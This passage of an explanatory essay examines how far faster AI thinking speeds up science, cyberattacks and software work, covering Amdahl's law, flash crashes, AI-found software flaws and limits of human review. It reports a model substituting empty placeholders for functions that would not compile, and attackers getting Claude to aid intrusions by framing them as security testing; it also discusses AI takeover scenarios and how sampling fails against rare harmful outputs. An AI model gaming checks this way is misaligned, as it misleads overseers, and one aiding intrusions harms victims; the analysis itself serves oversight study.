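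Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's laboratory confirmed that the virus transcribes the repeats into a set of short RNAs, but it had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. The search took less than a day, but Anthropic's page about the discovery, last modified on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement, still lists the function as unknown.

The history of CRISPR suggests how long collecting data and running experiments can take. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with existing databases. One group found matches for only 88 of about 4,500 stretches, but most were to viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass between bacteria, which suggested that CRISPR was a defence system. Experiments confirmed this in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed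 in 2012. A fast reader could perhaps have made the 2005 comparison a few years sooner, but not before the databases held the viral sequences.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. The resulting formula, Amdahl's law, applies to any process with a slowest step. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes S times faster:

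S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a project is thinking and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of tests would take a year and three days. Making the thinking instantaneous would save only three more days.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous thinking |
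|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme example. The company settled on its design in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing and trials took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, so a machine that designed the vaccine in a second would have brought it forward by about two days.

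In other work, analysis is a larger part of the delay. Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune (2026) that much of science is repetitive work on datasets and AI would let researchers reach the next experiment much faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude interpreted a contract laboratory's raw measurements of two chemical samples in 23 and 19 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that a chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour per sample. The laboratory's finished report on one of the samples, however, arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude was therefore at most about three times as fast as a chemist at the analysis, but more than 200 times as fast as the laboratory's whole process. Most of the four days was presumably waiting, some of which a laboratory could remove by giving the chemist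 less other work.

Applying Amdahl's law to a real project requires an estimate of how much of the time goes to thinking rather than testing, and it assumes that better thinking doesn't change the amount of testing needed. Most disagreement about fast AI in science is about that estimate and that assumption.

### How far the physical world slows things down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a large gain even after allowing for the wait for physical tests. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a task yields when only the intelligence applied to it increases. He listed five limits on those returns: the speed of the outside world (cells and animals, for example, grow at their own pace), missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human institutions, and the laws of physics.

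He still thought AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His main reason was that a small number of discoveries drive much of that progress, and scientists could have made many of them years earlier. CRISPR was one of his examples, because scientists noticed the repeats long before they had the gene-editing tool.

Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in research. Amdahl's law gives the same figure if thinking becomes instantaneous but a tenth of present research time cannot be shortened. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, but it is fairly restrained, given that he imagines millions of copies of the system working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The forecast also assumes that the AI can direct experiments, which a system with bounded input cannot do by itself.

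Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption moves at the speed of people and institutions. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In medicine and other risky fields, a system that does well in development can fail in use. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals.

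This is a strong argument about how soon AI will transform an economy, but it applies less well to deliberate harm. A hospital has to adopt a new treatment before anyone benefits, whereas only one group has to use a dangerous discovery for it to do harm.

Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, granted that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than people could. But he argued that somebody would still have to build and test it, and he saw limited room for AI to speed up those steps.

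*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a post from December 2018, makes a similar argument about an AI that tries to overpower governments. The AI would need new technology, which requires experiments, and then factories, energy and raw materials, which take years to put in place. A commenter answered with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by post that assemble themselves into machines, which then build more machines. The commenter supposed that the number of machines could double every 100 seconds, which would multiply it by about 5 × 10^21 in two hours.

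That reply depends entirely on the doubling time, and nobody has built anything that doubles so fast. The fastest-growing bacteria known take nearly ten minutes to double under ideal conditions. The scenario also assumes that the first design works without a test, which is the point in dispute.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps people with physical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

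Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference too small to mean anything. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

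The trial is the best direct evidence so far that good on-screen advice does not quickly turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. However, it used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The participants were also novices, so the result provides little evidence about how much AI helps someone who already has the manual skills.

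Skilled people can get much more from AI. In late 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This is the company's account of its own model, in a simple test system. GPT-5 proposed changes, and the results of each round of physical experiments informed the next. A system with only a fixed archive would lack this feedback.

### Replacing tests and choosing them better

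Some of Lee's readers doubted that testing has to take so long. One objected that simulations could in principle replace physical tests, given enough computing power. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so every simulation relies on simplifying assumptions, and only a physical test can show whether they were right. A supplier might also provide a part that does not match its specification.

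A reader answered that engineers simulate a skyscraper and get it right the first time, even when the design is new, rather than learning from a series of collapses. The reader argued that data and tests can substitute for each other, and asked why, if enough data can reduce the number of tests to one, it could never reduce it to zero.

The skyscraper is a good example for both of them. Its designers can skip the prototype because earlier engineers tested steel, concrete and wind loads, and because a new tower resembles old ones in the ways that matter. A simulation of this kind reuses old tests, so it can save a great deal of time where they cover the new case but becomes unreliable where they don't.

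AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, shows how much laboratory time an AI can save. Laboratories had spent about 50 years working out the shapes of roughly 170,000 proteins, often taking months or years over one. AlphaFold learned from those results and has since predicted more than 200 million. Many researchers now consult a prediction where they once needed an experiment. Scripps News notes that AlphaFold's strength comes from narrow, specialised data that people collected over decades. No comparable record exists for most questions in biology, such as whether a drug will harm the liver.

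An AI can also reduce the number of tests by choosing them well. Cool described agents that would narrow hundreds of possible experiments to the few most worth running. In an early example of good choices, Anthropic's Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to chosen targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says Claude produced working designs and beat human experts in some cases. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, but the results have not had outside peer review.

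This weakens the argument from Amdahl's law, because good thinking can also reduce the time spent on tests. If the ten-year project needed only half as much testing, it would take about six months instead of a year, and the overall speed-up would rise from 9.9 to nearly 20. Faster thinking alone could not achieve that, and someone would still have to run the remaining tests.

Adaptyv Bio, which took part in the protein tests, argues that AI will ultimately need to interact with the physical world and not just a static dataset. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells laboratory tests, but Anthropic similarly writes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Robots could shorten the wait, but Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that they are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks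 that a good student does almost by instinct.

### Whether harm needs fewer tests

The slowest step in making a medicine is a poor guide to the slowest step in making a weapon. Much of the testing in medicine exists to protect people. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers because regulators needed to know that the vaccine worked and would not hurt the healthy people who took it. Someone who wants to hurt people can skip that testing. A drug company also needs a product that works reliably and sells at a reasonable price, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

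An attacker still needs a weapon that works. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had plenty of money, trained scientists and several years to prepare. The gas killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped, and its earlier attempts to spread biological agents apparently made nobody ill. Its members had access to published science, and their difficulties were largely with production and delivery. An AI could have given them better advice, and today's systems might help such a group more than the 2025 trial suggests. The cult would still have had to make and release the weapons in secret, with little chance to practise on a realistic scale.

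Larger harms also tend to require more testing. A crude poison may need hardly any, but a weapon meant to kill millions would have to work outside the laboratory, under conditions its makers could not fully reproduce beforehand. The need for physical tests is therefore more reassuring about the largest disasters than about small attacks that use methods people already understand.

A system with bounded input can't run any of these tests itself. People have to run them and report the results, which gives a cautious owner a chance to notice where the work is heading. If the owner wants the weapon, this check offers no protection, and the remaining obstacles are the owner's skill, equipment and time.

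## Markets and software security: machines that outpaced human response

Automated trading programs provide real cases of machines outpacing human response. Their orders take effect as soon as the programs send them, whereas a system that needs a laboratory has to wait for the people who run the lab.

The basic relation is simple. Suppose a system does damage at a steady rate r. Then

damage before the response = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

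A fault that costs $1,000 a minute costs $30,000 if people take half an hour to stop it. If the system runs 1,000 times faster, the same half hour costs $30 million. To keep the loss at $30,000, people would have to notice, decide and act within 1.8 seconds. A faster way to stop the system would shorten only the time it takes to act, as better brakes would in Wiener's car.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

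On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4% when they fell another 5% or 6% within minutes. They then recovered most of that second fall almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes roughly this sequence:

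1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began to sell them on.
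3. With few other buyers left, these programs passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holding grew by only about 200.
4. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
5. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
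6. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of the company that runs the exchange, told a Senate committee that the E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and recovered to 1097 in the next three minutes, a rise of 3.8% (Duffy, 2010).

Many firms' trading systems shut themselves off when they detected extreme prices, which left some individual shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the Dow Jones index fell almost 9% from the day's opening and regained most of its sudden loss within 15 minutes.

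The cause is still in dispute. Golub and colleagues report that Nanex, a market-data company, rejected the regulators' account and instead blamed an overload of price quotes and delays in the data feeds. Nanex also found that the fund made most of its sales after the market reached its lowest point. According to the regulators, the fund had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, which is compatible with Nanex's finding. The fund may therefore have started the fall without accounting for most of it.

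Under either explanation, people had little time to respond. The fund company sold its contracts in about 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of the price.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its collapse is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

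In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop once it filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted the shares. The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old program.

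When trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old program, which kept buying and selling for orders it had already filled. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 small orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

| | Total | Average per minute | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
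| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

The loss per minute is only an average, because Knight did not know its final loss until it had disposed of the positions.

Knight's main problem was its response to the fault rather than slow detection. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up. They had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians looked for the cause while it continued to trade. One of their attempted repairs removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program on those as well.

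An automatic limit would have helped far more than a faster team. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit. At the average rate in the table, the faulty program passed it in less than a second, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC said the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

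Neither Knight's program nor the mutual fund's was intelligent. The fund's followed a single rule about trading volume, and Knight's had lost its counting function. Both used only the customers' orders and market data that people had chosen to supply. They were dangerous because they could trade without human approval. A clerk approving Knight's trades at one a second would have got through only 2,700 of the 4 million in 45 minutes, and would probably have questioned them long before then.

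### Price swings faster than a person can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much smaller and quicker events. They counted cases in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten on an average trading day.

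The researchers note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Most people take about a second to notice a signal and physically react to it. Price swings lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of the swings also followed a different statistical pattern once the researchers included swings shorter than about a second.

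Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this duration the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which only programs set prices. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), keeps that conclusion. Their explanation depends on the programs being simple. A program that has to act within milliseconds can use very little past information, so it has only a few strategies available, and many programs end up using the same one.

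In their model, each of N traders watches the last m price movements, which gives 2^(m+1) different strategies. When there are more strategies than traders, people and programs mostly act independently and their orders tend to cancel, so price swings grow only with the square root of N. When there are fewer strategies than traders, the traders move in crowds and the swings grow in proportion to N. If 1,000 traders each buy or sell one share, the typical imbalance would be about 32 shares if they acted independently, but it could approach 1,000 if they all followed the same rule.

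Golub and colleagues disagreed about the cause. They examined 5,140 of these events from four volatile months and traced about 68% to one kind of order, the intermarket sweep order. American rules generally require a trade to take the best price on any exchange, but they protect only the best offer on each exchange, not the slightly worse ones behind it. A trader using a sweep order takes the protected offers everywhere and sends the rest of the order to a single exchange, where it uses up offers at worse and worse prices even if other exchanges have better ones. On this account, a single large order under a badly designed rule can cause a crash without a crowd of programs.

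Johnson and colleagues argued that no regulation aimed at crashes could be responsible for the sudden price moves, because rises were as common as falls. That is a fair argument against blaming a rule that restricts only selling, but it doesn't affect Golub's explanation, because traders can also use sweep orders to buy.

A later study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), supports the critics' account of the cause. It reports 526 such swings in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a partly different 100 in 2021. The swings tended to come when few offers were on the market, often just after the main trading session opened or closed. Traders of any kind can cause such a shortage by cancelling offers, so Henrichs and colleagues think it makes little difference whether the traders are human. The increase is also less alarming than the totals suggest, because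 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back.

The criticism weakens the idea of a separate machine ecology, but not the claim that machines outpaced human response. Nobody could intervene before the price swing was over, whoever placed the order. Golub and colleagues note that when the exchange company BATS first sold its own shares in March 2012, the price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. BATS withdrew the shares that day. Most of the other events did little lasting harm, apart from losses to people who happened to trade during them.

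### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or limits trading when prices move too far. It detects the move and acts almost instantly, which gives people more time to decide what to do. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for people to decide much. If the regulators are right, it helped mainly by interrupting the selling long enough for buyers' orders to arrive. The evidence comes from a single afternoon, so nobody can be sure that the price would have kept falling without the pause.

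The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip that day because they required a 10% fall. The SEC therefore worked with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares, and price bands later replaced those pauses. Under the bands, exchanges reject trades too far from a share's recent average price and stop trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. The bands work at machine speed, but they are too wide to catch most of the swings that Johnson counted. A large company's share price can usually move 5% before it reaches the limit, while swings in Henrichs's data needed to exceed only 0.8% to be counted.

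Trading halts have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual shares caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of those funds held baskets of shares, which traders had trouble pricing when some of the shares had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it had closed the market early on two days. Investors had apparently hurried to sell before the breaker halted trading, which economists call the magnet effect.

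The American market-wide breakers did better in March 2020, when the start of the Covid-19 pandemic triggered them on four days. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that they had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. The thresholds may partly explain the difference. China's breaker stopped trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%, while the American breakers pause trading for 15 minutes at 7% and close the market only at 20%.

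A circuit breaker can work well if its designers choose a sensible limit and know in advance what to measure. In markets, they know to measure the price, because that is where the danger appears. Market authorities can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but there is no similar remedy for someone whose confidential files have been stolen.

### Flaws found in hours and repaired in weeks

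The Slammer worm, a 376-byte program that copied itself from one computer to another, began spreading in January 2003. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak and found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

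The damage from a worm grows exponentially at first. If n machines are infected at the start and the number doubles every d seconds, then n × 2^(T/d) machines are infected after T seconds. This growth continues until few vulnerable machines remain. At Slammer's early pace, a one-minute delay in responding meant about 130 times as many infected machines. The worm had no intelligence, but no team of people could have kept up with it.

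AI changes the earlier stage of finding the flaw. It can do this work with only a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

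Early in 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws. The model reported the first serious one after 20 minutes. By the time researchers had confirmed it and sent it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, the model searched nearly 6,000 files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla recognised 22 as security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and repaired most in the next release.

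Using a flaw was much harder for the model than finding one. In several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, it produced working attacks for only two of the vulnerabilities, and those worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed.

That limitation did not last long. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and could often turn them into working attacks. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic also said that over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. This was partly because the company had only recently begun to report them, but repair was still far behind discovery. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though Mozilla said in the same month that a single Firefox release had fixed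 271 flaws found by the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore measures skill at attacking but does not show whether real defenders would have responded in time. The model could also gather new information by exploring the network, which it cannot do when it has only source code.

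Repair takes longer because it has more stages. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a correction, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. Then every user has to install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches followed a group of flaws in devices that connect organisations to the internet. Organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of them within the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

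Much widely used software depends on a few volunteers. If a system sends them 112 reports in two weeks and they can handle two a day, they will have 84 left at the end, which is another six weeks of work. Many reports are also worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of bad AI-written submissions. Good reports still get attention, and a few months earlier curl's developers had made about 50 corrections after a researcher sent them problems that AI tools had found.

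The delay caused harm long before AI could find flaws. Microsoft released a repair for one Windows flaw in March 2017. The WannaCry worm used the same flaw 59 days later and disrupted hospitals across England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. It got Claude to help partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

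Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, then intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. They approved the move from examining a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and which data to take. The model did the technical tasks between those points on its own.

At the campaign's peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. Even at three a second, the model would make 10,800 requests in an hour, more than any human team could type. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and warning the victims, whereas the model did useful work in seconds.

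The model was fast but unreliable. Its results sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, or public information labelled as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check these results, so human review slowed them down too. Several outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its account.

The model's input in this campaign was not bounded, because it worked through tools connected to its targets' networks. The campaign still complicates the idea of human gatekeeping, because the attackers controlled the human gates at its most important steps. Those gates limited the campaign's speed but did nothing to protect the victims.

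### Whether defenders can keep up

The usual reply, listed by AI Impacts, is that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. This reply is strong in software security because defenders have the source code before anyone else and can search it before they release the program. A flaw they remove then never endangers users, however fast the attackers are. Mozilla's 271 repairs are good evidence that a well-staffed project can use the new systems on a large scale, and the DARPA contest suggests that AI can write many of the repairs too.

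Defenders' AI helps less with software already in use. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch is released to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, and a typical organisation takes 32 days to install the patch. The organisation is exposed for two days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for 31. A defender's AI that writes the patch in 45 minutes instead of a week lets both sides start sooner, but it doesn't shorten the 32 days the organisation takes to install it.

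People have good reasons for that last delay. A hospital can't restart a scanner during an examination, and a factory may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. Some old devices no longer have a manufacturer to write a fix. Browsers and phones avoid much of the delay by updating themselves, so older and more specialised equipment is likely to be the weak point.

Organisations could install all repairs automatically, but this gives the repair system direct authority to act. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand over the following days.

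## Whether people can check the output of a fast system

The case for human gatekeeping is that if a person must approve each output before it is used, a faster system only makes the review queue longer. A reviewer can leave a page unread for as long as she likes, unlike Wiener's driver, who is in danger because the car is already moving. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers before any of their owners had looked at it, and someone who had to approve it first might have tried it on one machine. The argument is strongest for a system with bounded input, which can act on the world only through the output that people review.

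Human review of a fast system's output depends on reviewers checking the output before they approve it and noticing what is wrong. Both become less likely as the queue of output awaiting review grows.

### Queues and random checks

If results arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog grows each day by the difference. With 100 arriving and 20 checked each day, it grows by 80 a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days. If the reviewers check results in order of arrival, they need 120 days to clear those 2,400, so a result that arrives on day 30 waits about four months. The wait grows by four days each day and reaches four years by the end of the first year.

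Queues can be long even when reviewers keep up on average. If results arrive at random and the time to check each one varies randomly, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to the end of the check as 1/(c − a) days, where c is the average number of results reviewers can check per day and a is the average number that arrive. If reviewers can check 20 a day, this time is a quarter of a day when 16 arrive, one day at 19, and ten days at 19.9. A slightly faster system can therefore cause long delays for a team that seemed to be keeping up.

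Reviewers who cannot check everything can check a random sample. The formula for repeated attempts at a problem applies here too, so when 1% of the results are flawed, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw. That number hardly changes if the batch is a thousand times larger. Rare flaws are much harder to find:

| Bad items among 10,000 | Chance that 299 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
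|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every flaw in the outputs she checks. If she notices only half of them, she needs about 600 checks instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs. Sampling is a good way to learn how reliable a system usually is, but it offers little protection against a single output that would do great harm.

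### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have had this kind of queue for some time. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

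The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because other methods gave smaller estimates and nobody had assigned the tools at random. The reviewers' workload is certain, because it depends only on how many requests arrived. Requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

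| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of requests was growing. For every 100 requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to 310, and about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People approved more code but do not seem to have read more of it carefully.

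Late in the study, while its reviewers were falling behind, the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval. This gave the AI direct authority to act on requests that a person would previously have had to approve. Much of the unread work went ahead, whereas the queue argument relies on unread work waiting.

The software did not obviously get worse. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss major incidents and slow decay. Perhaps the lost reviews had not been catching many faults, or the AI reviewers caught as many. Either explanation would be reassuring about everyday faults, but not about rare, serious ones, which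 a company could go years without encountering.

This was one company, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. The evidence from public projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 collections of openly published code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the requests to change code that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But that group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

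AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written requests at their company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

### From more code to more software

Reviewing is only one of the human steps between writing a program and releasing it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code, agents that work in conversation with the programmer, and agents that work alone raised the number of saved changes by a cumulative 40%, 140% and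 180%, respectively. Released software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, each is useless without a matching amount of the other, like left and right shoes. At a very high elasticity, either can replace the other. If A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important, the usual formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

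output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 gives an output of 1.24, and making A infinite raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the pattern matches Amdahl's law, with people as the slowest step.

This result is more encouraging about human checking than the company's experience. Across GitHub as a whole, the extra code mostly did not become extra released software, so something was still limiting releases. The study does not establish that it was review. Deciding what to build, testing it and finding users also take human time, and a programmer may leave a project unreleased without ever checking it.

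### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program that runs software written in JavaScript, shows how people can check output when nobody could read all of it in time. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026, using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account of a success.

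Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, which is brisk for careful reading, one person would need about 315 working days to review it. Sumner completed the change on the eleventh day, and relied on several kinds of checking:

1. Before the main run, he spent about three hours working out rules for translating Zig into Rust, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files.
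2. For each piece of code, one copy of the model wrote it and two others looked for faults. The reviewers received only the change itself, without the writer's reasoning.
3. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejected code that broke the language's rules. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors.
4. Bun's existing test suite ran on every supported platform, with more than a million individual checks on each of the three that Sumner lists.
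5. Sumner watched the process, confirmed that the tests were really running, and compared much of the old and new code by hand.

He corrected the process more often than the code. When the model began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, he told the copies of the model reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. One person could supervise a million lines of code this way because a fault in the method showed up in many places at once.

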